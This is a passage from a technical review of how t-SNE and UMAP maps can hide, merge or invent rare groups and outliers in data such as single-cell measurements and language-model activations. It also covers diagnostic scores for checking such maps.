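This fits the calculation. At a perplexity of 155, a point in a group of 100 has only 99 neighbors in its group, so some of its affinity must go to points outside. The nearest of these are the 400 points in the other small clusters. If they are all about equally far away, the same equation gives them about 10% of the point's affinity. This fairly small share was therefore enough to move whole groups. But the smallest group still had more than three times as many members as the lower perplexity, so the test doesn't show what happens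 to a group of ten.

Kobak and Berens chose a perplexity of 155 because their rule of thumb for bringing out large-scale structure is 1% of the sample size. This rule is risky for anyone looking for anomalies. It would give a perplexity of about 1,300 for the 131,072 LLaMa vectors that Ning and colleagues collected at one layer. Each of the 64 identical first-token vectors would then have at least 32% of its affinity with tokens outside their group. Kobak and Berens recommend combining the large perplexity with the usual 30, which should protect small groups better than the large value alone.

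In real data, a rare group can stay together but land in a misleading place. Kobak and Berens mapped 27,499 cells from the mouse retina and found that several very distinct but very rare clusters appeared in the middle of the map instead of at its edge. This may be because they start t-SNE from a PCA map. A small group has little influence on the first two PCA axes, so it can start near the centre even if it is far away in other directions. A reader who looks for anomalies only around the edge of the map would miss these clusters.

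A much smaller group can also form its own cluster. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people and found several t-SNE clusters that each contained a few people from a single family. At a perplexity of 30, a person in a family of five would have 58% of their affinity with their relatives if the rest were spread evenly over 100 other people. UMAP produced larger, tighter clusters corresponding to regions of the world, which is consistent with its stronger attraction.

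The number of neighbours can also make a group appear or disappear. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared cells from mouse embryos grown in the womb with cells from embryos grown outside it. They made UMAP and t-SNE maps with this number set to 5 and to 50. Some populations seemed to occur in only one kind of embryo at one setting, but merged into the surrounding cells at the other. They judged this from density contours, which can hide a few points, but biologists read maps the same way.

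Finally, a small group may be on the map but hidden under other points. De Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing the larger groups first, or drawing the points in random order. Someone searching for an unknown group can't choose to draw it last, but they can still use random order. Making the points smaller and more transparent also helps.

### Why a cluster's area doesn't show its variety

t-SNE and UMAP also remove most differences in density. Suppose one cluster of 500 photographs is an enlarged copy of another, with every distance ten times as large. If the clusters are far apart, each point's neighbours are all in its own cluster. t-SNE then chooses widths ten times as large for the sparse cluster, and

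$$\exp\left(-\frac{(10D)^2}{2(10\sigma)^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

All the affinities within the two clusters are equal, so they give t-SNE no basis for drawing one cluster larger than the other. UMAP also loses the difference in scale, because the distance to the nearest neighbour and the local width both grow tenfold. A cluster's area on the map depends mostly on how many points it has, since the points repel one another.

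On the map, a cluster of 500 nearly identical photographs can look as varied as a cluster of 500 very different ones. If unusual inputs form a sparse region, the map may shrink it into a compact cluster that looks like one well-defined type.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with data that was already two-dimensional, so a map could have preserved everything. t-SNE and UMAP separated the clusters well but misrepresented their densities, while densMAP, a variant of UMAP designed to preserve density, did better. In the mouse embryo data, Chari and Pachter picked out groups of three to eight cells, with the cells in each group all about equally far apart. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way.

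### Adding a constant to every squared distance

A map can also make weak clusters look strong, as with the impostor dataset of Bergam and colleagues. It relies on the fact that adding a constant *C* to all squared distances doesn't change the possible t-SNE maps, which they prove in one step. With the width unchanged, the constant multiplies every bell-curve weight $G_{ij}$ in t-SNE's formula by the same factor, $\kappa_i = e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. The new share of point *j* is therefore

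$$\frac{\kappa_i\, G_{ij}}{\kappa_i \sum_{k\neq i} G_{ik}} = p_{j|i}$$

The shares are the same, so they also have the required perplexity, and t-SNE uses this width. All the affinities therefore stay the same, and every layout has the same loss as before.

Points with these new distances always exist. One way to construct them is to give each point its own extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds *C*/2 + *C*/2 = *C* to their squared distance.

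For example, suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance turns 1 and 9 into 101 and 109, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same set of maps from either set of distances.

Bergam and colleagues built their impostor of the blood-cell data by shrinking all the squared distances until the largest was tiny, adding 1 to each, and calculating coordinates that fit the result. The difference between the two datasets was visible in a grid of all the pairwise distances, but not in the t-SNE maps. The UMAP maps of the real and impostor data also looked alike, except that the clusters were in different positions. The added constant does affect UMAP, because its weights use distances instead of squared distances,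 but each point keeps the same list of neighbours.

The same construction works for any t-SNE map. Shrinking the dataset that produced the map and adding a constant gives a nearly equidistant dataset with the same map. Nearly equidistant data can therefore produce any map that t-SNE can produce. Theorem 9 rules out some maps for any dataset, such as one with a single point hundreds of diameters from the rest.

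In anomaly screening, a small, clearly separate group of points on the map may therefore contain inputs that are more similar to each other than to the rest, but only by a fraction of a percent.

### When ignoring the constant helps

Bergam and colleagues concede that this property may also be useful, because random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Suppose each vector has 4,096 numbers, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise adds about 82 to every squared distance (2 × 4,096 × 0.1²), and this amount typically varies by only about 2 between pairs.

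If squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, adding about 82 to each makes them about 83 and 91. The ordinary distances are then about 9.1 and 9.5, so the clusters are barely noticeable. The shared increase doesn't affect t-SNE, which can still separate them. In one experiment by Bergam and colleagues, two Gaussian clusters looked much the same on t-SNE maps as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, even though the distances between points became more alike.

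Ignoring the constant improves the map if the constant comes from measurement noise. But if it comes from some real peculiarity of each input, ignoring it makes the inputs in a cluster look more alike than they are.

An isolated outlier is an extreme case of such a peculiarity. The property that filters out noise also cancels the outlier's extra distance, which hides how isolated it is.

### Fragments at low perplexity

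At a low perplexity, t-SNE can break a continuous group into many small pieces. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping round clouds on a plane. At a perplexity of 5, the map showed many small clusters that were not in the data.

They used their leave-one-out map to trace this to the loss, again moving one new input between two cluster centres. At a low perplexity, the loss for the new point had many local minima scattered across the map, and the point stopped in one minimum and then jumped to another. In a full run, points probably get stuck in such minima and form small clusters around them. With only about five effective neighbours, each small clump can create its own minimum. A higher perplexity averages the attraction over more neighbours, which smooths the loss.

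Liu and colleagues found the same problem in data from real cells. For 421 mouse stem cells, one automatic method gave a perplexity of 3, which produced many small clusters. Their own method, which uses a point-wise diagnostic called the singularity score, gave 25. The map then had fewer of these fragments, and the correlation between neighbour distances on the map and in the original space rose from 0.50 to 0.56. In a set of mouse brain cells, fragments still appeared at a perplexity of 10 but not at 95.

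The right perplexity therefore depends on the dataset. Liu and colleagues warn that a very high perplexity can merge clusters and remove fine structure.

No single perplexity setting is reliable for a group of ten inputs. The group can keep all its affinity among its own members only at a perplexity of 9 or less, where fragments of about the same size may also appear. At 30 or 100, most fragments disappear, but the group may merge with a larger cluster. A cluster that appears at only one setting could therefore be a real rare group or a fragment, and a reader has to compare the inputs in the original space to tell which.

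### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists disagree about whether t-SNE and UMAP maps are worth drawing. Chari and Pachter consider them counter-productive for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space with its 30 nearest on the map, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they share no cells. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share only about 14 of their 30 cells.

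Chari and Pachter also trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures, which compared the distances between cell types and the spread within them. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but argued that both measures test only how well a map preserves distances. They added other measures, including how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belong to the same type. The rate was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. Every method preserved fewer than 40% of a cell's true neighbours, so t-SNE and UMAP usually replaced a true neighbour with another cell of the same type.

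Many of the type labels came from clustering the same data, which could favour maps that show the same clusters. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same neighbour graph for both the clustering and the map. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating cells with known types, and they reached the same conclusion. Their case against the elephant-shaped map is therefore convincing for cell types in general.

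The 90% is much weaker evidence about rare types, because it is an average over all cells and misplacing a few barely changes it. The measure also doesn't suit very small groups. In a type with five cells, each cell has only four others of its type, so at most four of its ten neighbours can match it, even on a perfect map. The low overlap between neighbour lists doesn't show whether rare groups survive either, since a group can stay together on a map that gets the order of its members wrong.

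Both sides agree that maps distort distances and shouldn't be trusted blindly. Lause and colleagues still recommend using maps to form hypotheses, including about whether outlying clusters exist, as long as researchers then test those hypotheses in the original data. Chari and Pachter object that readers can't know in advance which features of a map are real, and would do better to analyse the original data directly. Testing in the original data can expose a false cluster, but it won't recover a rare group that the map has merged into a larger cluster, because researchers won't see the group on the map and so won't think to test for it.

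## What is different about neural network activations?

t-SNE and UMAP use only the distances between vectors, so they can distort activations in all the ways that they distort pixels or gene measurements. How often they hide an anomaly may differ, because this depends on how many of the anomalies are isolated, have companions or lie near the average. Language models also produce some vectors with a few extremely large numbers. And researchers usually rescale, average or sample activations before drawing a map, which can remove an anomaly before t-SNE or UMAP even starts.

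### Maps as evidence about a network

*Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to map what a neural network has learned. These articles treat separate clusters on the map as a sign that the network has learned the right features.

Draganov and Dohn tested this idea informally on their colleagues. They trained an image classifier, VGG11, on the MNIST digits and mapped its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The network classified more than 90% of the digits correctly at three of the stages, but only 72% at the other. When colleagues tried to identify the less accurate stage from the maps, they were right about half the time.

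Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the maps may have helped a little. But Draganov and Dohn don't say how many colleagues took part. If there were eight, at least four would be right by chance about 11% of the time.

MNIST also makes the test harder than most, because the digits form nearly separate clusters even on a t-SNE map of the raw pixels. Clear clusters in a layer may therefore have little to do with training. VGG11 also has layers after the mapped one, and errors that arise there wouldn't appear on the map. The test was about classes rather than anomalies, but readers who can't tell that a network gets more than a quarter of the images wrong could easily overlook a few strange ones.

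Some researchers limit their claims for this reason. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses UMAP to map susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. It warns that UMAP loses global structure and evens out density, and relies only on large-scale patterns that also hold in the original space. This is sensible, but it leaves out rare inputs, which are usually too few to form large-scale patterns.

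### A few extremely large numbers

Ning and colleagues tested whether the long vector at the first position of a passage depends on which token is there. They tried every token in the vocabularies of GPT-2 and LLaMa in that position, and the vast majority of LLaMa's tokens produced a long vector. The length therefore comes mainly from the position and is a poor indicator of whether the text is unusual.

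Most of this length comes from a few dimensions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how these "massive activations" arise in Llama 2 7B. The model passes each vector through 64 blocks, and each block adds its output to the vector. In an early block, the output in a few dimensions grows with the square of the input's alignment with one direction. The first token aligns well, so all these dimensions become extreme together. Later blocks add far smaller amounts, so the extreme values persist until a block near the end cancels them.

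In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62. A token's vector can therefore be an extreme outlier on a map of a middle layer but have an ordinary length on a map of the first or last layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the extreme values emerge abruptly and the affected vectors then keep a stable direction.

Suppose a token's activation vector has 4,096 numbers, two of which are 1,000 while the rest are random with a typical size of 1. This vector is about 1,417 units from an ordinary one without the two extreme values, while two ordinary vectors are only about 91 units apart. Two vectors with the same extreme values are also about 91 units apart, because these values cancel when we subtract one vector from the other. With enough passages, tokens with these extreme values form a rare group and can fill each other's neighbour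 lists. On a map of a single passage, the first token may be the only one with such values, and t-SNE or UMAP would then pull it towards ordinary tokens.

Other tokens can have extreme values too, and these are often attention sinks, tokens to which the model gives a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they include full stops, commas, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of". Someone who searches a language model's activations for isolated vectors may therefore find mostly punctuation.

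A single dimension can also affect the network's computation without changing the map much. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the extreme values appear only when one number in the block's input passes a threshold. Two tokens on opposite sides of that threshold could be close neighbours before the block, because the thousands of other numbers largely determine the distance between them.

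Draganov and Dohn use points on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space to show how UMAP can miss extreme values in one dimension. When they added noise in the third dimension that included some very large values, the PCA map changed but the UMAP map stayed much the same. The UMAP map also barely changed when they added a line of points sticking straight out of the sheet. Their example has only three dimensions, but UMAP's guaranteed links work the same way in 4,096.

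### Euclidean or cosine distance?

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance, two common measures, can change which input counts as the anomaly. Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the activation vectors. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on direction. The table compares two inputs with an ordinary one.

| Input | Vector | Euclidean distance from the ordinary input | Cosine distance from the ordinary input | Vector after rescaling to length 1 |
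|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| A | (50, 0) | 40 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (6, 8) | 8.9 | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

By Euclidean distance, A is the clear outlier. By cosine distance, A is identical to the ordinary input and B is the outlier.

Rescaling every vector to length 1 has the same effect as choosing cosine distance. For two rescaled vectors *u* and *v* with an angle θ between them,

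$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

so both measures then put a point's neighbours in the same order. A now has exactly the same vector as the ordinary input, and no method of drawing maps can separate them.

Ning and colleagues used cosine distance for their UMAP maps, based on the idea that concepts correspond to directions. They also left the first token out of many of their maps because the length of its vector could obscure everything else. Both choices are reasonable for studying the other tokens but would be poor for finding inputs with unusually long vectors.

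The design of the models gives some support for using cosine distance. In Llama models, each block first rescales its input to a standard length, so it responds to the vector's direction. But the original length still matters, because the model adds the block's output to the original vector. If the output has length 10 and is at right angles to the original vector, it turns a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees but one of length 1,000 by only about 0.6 degrees. An unusually long vector is therefore much harder for later blocks to turn, and cosine distance ignores this difference.

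Cosine distance also makes vectors that share the same extreme values look nearly identical. In the example with two values of 1,000, two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.998, even if their other 4,094 numbers are unrelated. These vectors form a very tight cluster, in which an unusual first token would be hard to find.

A similar problem arises when all the vectors in a layer share a common direction. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles. The cosine distance between two ordinary inputs is then 0.01. An anomaly with an individual part of length 3 is about 0.047 from each ordinary input, nearly five times as far.

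Many researchers subtract the average vector first, which removes the shared part. The remaining individual parts are all at right angles, so every cosine distance becomes about 1 and the anomaly no longer stands out, though it still would by Euclidean distance. Subtracting the average or using cosine distance can be harmless alone, but combining them hides this anomaly.

### Rescaling each dimension

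Researchers also rescale each dimension separately, usually by dividing it by its standard deviation, so that a few extreme dimensions don't determine all the distances. This can hide smaller anomalies, because extreme values increase the standard deviation.

Ning and colleagues collected 131,072 LLaMa vectors at one layer. Suppose the 64 first tokens have a value of 1,000 in some dimension where other tokens vary by about 1. The standard deviation in that dimension is then about 22. If another token has a value of 10 there, ten times the usual variation, dividing by 22 gives 0.45. In a dimension without extreme values, an ordinary token varies by 1 after rescaling, so the anomaly now looks smaller than ordinary variation.

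Dividing by the largest value is even more sensitive to extremes. In the same example, the value of 10 would become 0.01. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, replaced this kind of scaling with one based on standard deviations. They also summarised the activations in each channel (the outputs of one filter) by estimating how common different values were, but only within about 2.6 standard deviations of the average, to reduce the influence of outliers. This suits a search for common patterns but discards the values that someone looking for anomalies might need most.

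### What PCA, averaging and sampling can lose

Researchers often use PCA to shorten the vectors before running t-SNE or UMAP. This can discard a rare group even if it is far from the other inputs. If a fraction *f* of the inputs lies a distance *s* away in one direction, the group adds variance of

$$f(1-f)s^2$$

in that direction. For 100 inputs in a million at a distance of 30, this is only about 0.09.

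Suppose PCA keeps 512 directions, each with a variance of at least 1, and the group's direction has a variance of 0.01 without the group. Including the group raises that variance to only 0.10, so PCA drops the direction. It does so even though the group is 30 units from the rest of the data, which is 300 times the rest's standard deviation in that direction. The group would need to be about 100 units away for PCA to keep the direction.

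Ning and colleagues made all their maps from LLaMa vectors reduced to fewer dimensions, but measured vector length using all 4,096. Someone looking for anomalies should also take measurements from the full vectors.

Researchers often average the vectors of all the tokens in a passage to get one point per passage, which causes a different loss by diluting anomalies in single tokens. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, a single token that is 100 units out in some direction shifts the average by only 0.05. If the other tokens vary independently by about 1 unit in that direction, the average already varies by about 0.02 from passage to passage. The anomaly has shrunk from 100 times the usual variation to about twice, which is unremarkable among thousands of passages.

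Image models have the same problem when researchers average over positions in an image. *ChannelExplorer* criticises earlier tools that map average activations, because users can't inspect individual images with them. Averages can still be useful for studying what inputs have in common. Ning and colleagues averaged over passages to show the effect of a token's position more clearly. This worked because it removed the differences between passages, but someone looking for an unusual passage would need those differences.

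Finally, a map of a sample can show only inputs that are in the sample. If 100 inputs in a million are anomalous, the chance that a random sample of 5,000 contains none of them is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{5{,}000} \approx 0.61$$

If a certain kind of input occurs once in every 10,000, a sample of about 30,000 is needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. t-SNE and UMAP would probably draw a single example near ordinary inputs, because the sample contains no others like it. UMAP needs roughly five examples to keep a group separate, and a sample of 5,000 has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including at least that many.

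Adding more points to a finished map doesn't fully solve this. Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 vectors, then placed 500,000 others on the fitted map. UMAP places each new vector according to its neighbours among the fitted ones. If the fitted sample contains no members of a rare group, UMAP places the group's new members using only ordinary neighbours, even if there are hundreds of new members.

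### False clusters in a radio receiver

DeepRx is the neural network radio receiver whose activations UMAP may have split into pieces. Tuononen and colleagues looked for clusters in those activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm similar to DBSCAN.

In the network's last block, HDBSCAN found 139 clusters without UMAP, containing about 19,000 of the 40,000 inputs. After UMAP reduced the data to five dimensions, HDBSCAN found 1,176 clusters containing about 24,000 inputs. The clusters found without UMAP were easier to interpret. Some were at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clear the radio signal is. The UMAP clusters had no clear physical meaning.

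These clusters averaged about 20 inputs each, so many could look like rare groups to someone screening for anomalies. The data had been reduced to five dimensions, not two, so a lack of room on a flat map can't explain the clusters.

The results also changed erratically with the settings. In an earlier layer, with a minimum cluster size of 9, HDBSCAN found 2 clusters after UMAP reduced the data to five dimensions, 371 after UMAP reduced it to ten, and 6 without UMAP. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that UMAP was too unstable to use before clustering.

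Their evidence for tearing is indirect, because nobody knows the correct clusters. Some of the 1,176 clusters could reflect an unmeasured property of the signals. But classical receivers adjust gradually to noise, so it is plausible that the activations also change gradually and that many of the boundaries between clusters are false.

Tuononen and colleagues still used two-dimensional UMAP maps to show how the activations change with the signal-to-noise ratio. When they summarised the activations with their own method, the map showed two paths that meet where the signal is weakest. The gradual change in colour along each path is fairly good evidence that the activations vary with the ratio, because they measured the ratio independently of the map. The gap between the paths is weaker evidence, since UMAP can create gaps that aren't in the data.

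### Tests on language models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure directly how often t-SNE or UMAP places real anomalies in a language model's activations among ordinary points. Measuring this would require identifying the anomalies in the original space, then counting how many the map misplaces in this way. Liu and colleagues did something similar with an image classifier and photographs of textures. The closest test on a language model's vectors is by Bergam and colleagues, who added artificial outliers to the BBC articles. They designed these outliers to be isolated, so the result doesn't show how often a map misplaces real anomalies.

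In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mapped real mistakes by a language model. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems, then used UMAP with cosine distance to map the final-layer vectors for one digit of the answer. The map had ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write. Most mistakes were in the sparse areas between these clusters or between smaller groups within them.

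This map seems to have kept many borderline cases between clusters, whereas isolated borderline inputs tend to jump to one side. Similar neighbours may explain the difference. Most of the errors were off by one because the model carried the wrong amount from the columns to the right, so many of them probably had similar errors or near-errors nearby. Wen and colleagues also checked the geometry in the original space, but they used the known answers to colour the mistakes red. Without the colours, readers could see that some points were between clusters, but not which were mistakes.

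Wen and colleagues also added ten reference vectors to the map, one for each digit, taken from the part of the model that chooses the next token. They say these did not alter the geometry of the activations. This is true in the original space, but the reference vectors could still have affected the map. If many activations have their digit's vector as a near neighbour, that vector could pull them together and tighten the clusters. Redrawing the map without the ten vectors would test this.

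Ning and colleagues started with outliers on a map and traced them back to the text. One passage, from a recipe, had a single outlier, the full stop after the heading "Russian Pancakes". In another passage, which contained a repeated vertical bar, 134 of the 137 outliers came from that token and 3 from another formatting mark. The same marks also occurred elsewhere without being outliers.

The map included 44 vectors for each token, taken from many layers. An unusual token's vectors can therefore have close neighbours, because those from adjacent layers may be similar. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since all the outliers in each passage came from a single layer. Ning and colleagues also ruled out very short vectors, whose directions can be almost random. The shortest vector had a length of 0.87, compared with a median of 5.73.

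They couldn't rule out that UMAP's settings caused some of the outliers, although a full day of adjusting the settings didn't get rid of them. Their search started from the map, so it couldn't find any unusual vectors that UMAP had drawn inside the main cluster.

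## How can a map be checked against the activations?

Anyone who still has the activation vectors can check a map by comparing each point's neighbours and distances on the map with those in the original space. The usual scores average this comparison over the whole dataset, so one outlier placed too close to other points barely changes them. Point-wise diagnostics score each point separately, but most detect unstable positions or wrong neighbours. A distant outlier can have a stable position and the correct neighbours but still be too close to them on the map, which only a comparison of distances shows.

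### Scores for a whole map

Trustworthiness measures how many false neighbours a map contains and how far off they are. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) credits the measure to Kaski and colleagues. One way to write its formula is

$$\text{trustworthiness} = 1 - \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in F_i} (r_{ij} - k), \qquad W = \frac{nk}{2}\,(2n-3k-1)$$

Here *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of neighbours checked for each point. The set $F_i$ contains the false neighbours of point *i*, which are among its *k* nearest points on the map but not in the original space. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if *j* is the nearest point to *i* in the original space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on.

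With *k* = 15, a false neighbour that is really the 16th nearest point adds 1 to the sum, and one that is really the 1,000th nearest adds 985. *W* is the largest possible sum, so a map without false neighbours scores 1 and the worst possible map scores 0.

Continuity measures the opposite error, where the map separates true neighbours, and uses the same *W*:

$$\text{continuity} = 1 - \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in L_i} (\hat{r}_{ij} - k)$$

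The set $L_i$ contains the lost neighbours of point *i*, which are among its *k* nearest points in the original space but not on the map. The term $\hat{r}_{ij}$ is the rank of point *j* by distance from *i* on the map. Low trustworthiness is therefore a sign that the map may hide anomalies, while a map with low continuity may make normal inputs look anomalous.

Neighbour overlap is a simpler measure. It is the average fraction of a point's *k* nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its *k* nearest on the map. *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (2011) calculates scores of this kind from a co-ranking matrix, a table with a row for each rank in the original space and a column for each rank on the map. Each pair of points adds one to the cell that matches its rank in each space, so a map that preserves every rank has counts only on the diagonal.

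Overlap counts the pairs whose ranks are both at most *k*. It detects false neighbours but doesn't measure how far off they are, since one that is really 16th counts the same as one that is really 4,999th. It also depends on *k*, so *Efficient visualization of chemical space* combines the results for all neighbourhood sizes.

The correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the map also reflects long-range errors. Spearman's correlation ranks all pairs of points by distance in each space and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

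A map can do very well on one of these scores and poorly on another. In *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent*, Susam and Mu (2026) made a t-SNE map of about 13,800 kidney cells at a perplexity of 30. Its trustworthiness was 0.9952, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.5564. This gap is expected because t-SNE preserves neighbours and mostly ignores long distances. Susam and Mu note that a single number can't show where on the map the errors are or why they occurred.

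### One outlier among 5,000 points

Suppose a map of 5,000 points is perfect except for one distant outlier, which is now among the 15 nearest map neighbours of 15 ordinary points. In the original space, the outlier is farther from each of them than any other point is. Its rank is therefore 4,999, and it adds 4,984 to the sum 15 times. With *k* = 15, this lowers trustworthiness by

$$\frac{2 \times 15 \times 4{,}984}{5{,}000 \times 15 \times 9{,}954} \approx 0.0002$$

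The other scores also change very little. The correlation in the table is based on the assumption that the outlier's distances on the map are spread evenly over the whole range.

| Score | Fall due to the outlier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.0002 | 15 false neighbours, each with the worst possible rank |
| Continuity | 0.00000004 | 15 true neighbours slip from the top 15 to 16th place |
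| Neighbour overlap | 0.0002 | 15 of 75,000 neighbours are wrong |
| Spearman correlation | 0.0008 | Only 4,999 of 12.5 million pairs include the outlier |

A trustworthiness of 0.9952 would become 0.9950, and nobody would suspect a hidden anomaly from that.

An average trustworthiness score can also hide damage to a rare group. The kidney data included nine podocytes, a type of filter cell. If all nine had the worst possible neighbours, the average would fall by only 0.0007, and it was already 0.0048 below 1. The score therefore can't show whether the map preserved the podocytes. They did form a tiny island on the map, as the language model that inspected it for Susam and Mu noted. About 75% of the cells were of one type, so the average mostly reflects how well the map preserved that type.

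This matters when people use overall scores to choose a map's settings. In the kidney example, the language model raised the perplexity from 30 to 80 after reading the scores and the picture. The higher perplexity makes it harder for a group of nine to keep its affinity within the group, and losing that affinity would hardly change the scores.

Averaging over smaller regions makes a badly placed point somewhat easier to detect. *AutoManifold* (Susam, Kang and Mu, 2026) divides the data into local patches and rates how difficult each one is to map. One badly placed point affects an average over 100 points fifty times as much as an average over 5,000. However, a patch's score doesn't identify which point is badly placed.

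### Why correct neighbours are not enough

Calculating trustworthiness separately for each point can single out the wrong points. If the outlier's 15 nearest points on the map are also its 15 nearest in the original space, it gets a perfect score of 1. The errors instead lower the scores of the 15 ordinary points around it to about 0.93.

It's better to add up the penalties by the false neighbour that causes them. The outlier in the example then has a total of 15 × 4,984, which would stand out clearly. The pairs of points that produce such large penalties are in the corner of the co-ranking matrix for points very far apart in the original space and very close on the map. A good map has few pairs there, so a researcher can list them and inspect the inputs.

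Even this can fail if the map places the outlier just outside a cluster. The points at the cluster's edge may all have 15 closer neighbours on the map, so the outlier is on none of their lists. If the outlier's own neighbours are also correct, every neighbour score is perfect, even though the map may have shrunk its distance from the cluster from hundreds of cluster widths to a small gap. Ranks don't capture this change, because the farthest point has the same rank whether it is slightly farther away than the others or a thousand times farther.

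Comparing distances directly shows when a map has placed an outlier beside points that are far from it in the original space. For each point, one averages the original-space distances to its 15 nearest neighbours on the map, then divides by the typical value of this average for those neighbours. If an outlier is on average 200 units from its map neighbours and their own average is typically 10, the ratio is 20. For most ordinary points, it would be near 1. Checking 5,000 points requires only 75,000 distances, so it is quick even for long vectors.

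Some overall scores also use the actual distances. The simplest is raw stress, which *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* defines as the sum of squared differences between original and map distances:

$$\sum_{i<j} (D_{ij} - d_{ij})^2$$

A single outlier can have a large effect on stress. Suppose that 5,000 ordinary points are about 10 units apart and the map gets each distance between them wrong by 1. If the map shows an outlier 10 units from all of them when it is really 100 units away, the outlier's pairs contribute about three quarters of the total stress. But t-SNE and UMAP maps change nearly all distances and have an arbitrary scale, so their stress is usually high whether or not there is an outlier.

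Nearest neighbours in the original space can help test whether a small, separate cluster on the map is a real rare group. For a cluster of ten points, the test finds each point's nine nearest neighbours in that space. If the group is real, most of these neighbours are also in the cluster, and points outside it are clearly farther away. Many of the neighbours lie elsewhere on the map if the cluster is a fragment of a larger one. The software described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* helps by flagging neighbourhoods that the map has torn apart and letting users explore them.

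All these comparisons should use the full activation vectors, since a check against vectors that PCA has shortened can't reveal what PCA discarded.

### Perturbation scores: moving one input

Liu and colleagues developed two point-wise diagnostics from their leave-one-out map. The perturbation score measures how far a point jumps on the map when its activation vector changes by a moderate amount. For point *i*, the calculation has four steps:

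1. Freeze all the other points on the map.
2. Shift the activation vector of point *i* by a chosen length λ along the direction in which the data varies most.
3. Recalculate the affinities and find the map position with the lowest loss for point *i*.
4. Repeat this for the opposite direction, and for the next two PCA directions both ways, then take the largest of the six jumps.

As a formula, the score is

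$$\max_{e \,\in\, \{\pm e_1,\, \pm e_2,\, \pm e_3\}} \| f_i(x_i + \lambda e) - y_i \|$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector, $y_i$ is its position on the map, $e_1$ to $e_3$ are the three PCA directions, and $f_i$ gives the new position. An input in the middle of a cluster barely moves. One that is almost equally close to two clusters may jump from one to the other, which gives it a high score.

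The user has to choose the length λ. On activations from an image classifier, Liu and colleagues found that mostly the same points had high scores when λ was 1, 2 or 3. Distances can be much larger or smaller in other layers, so the user needs to test λ again for each layer.

They checked the score on simulated data with five overlapping clusters and known cluster labels. For each point, they estimated the probability of belonging to each cluster, first from the original data and then from the map, and compared the entropy of the two sets of probabilities. A point with a 50% chance of belonging to either of two clusters has an entropy of 0.69. If the map changes those probabilities to 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.06. Points whose entropy fell sharply also tended to have high perturbation scores, although the score doesn't use the labels.

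The score is well suited to inputs between clusters, but it probably misses many distant outliers. Suppose an outlier is 200 units from one cluster and 220 from another. Shifting it by 2 units leaves the same cluster clearly nearest, so its position on the map barely changes. The low score correctly reflects this stability, but the map still doesn't show that the outlier is 200 units from the nearest cluster.

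The score also can't measure how an input near the average of the data disrupts the rest of the map, because the calculation keeps all the other points fixed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not capture distortions from other causes, such as the starting layout.

### Did it find the texture images?

Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on the texture photographs that t-SNE had placed among deer, trucks and automobiles. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen texture scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

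They compared it with two detectors that don't use the map. Kernel PCA learns curved patterns in the data and flags inputs that don't fit them, while a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the data. The table gives the average areas for three selected clusters. The last column is illustrative and assumes the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Method | Average area under the ROC curve | Ordinary images flagged, out of 1,000, when it finds half the textures |
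|---|---|---|
| Perturbation score | 0.75 | 170 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.698 | 230 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.410 | 630 |

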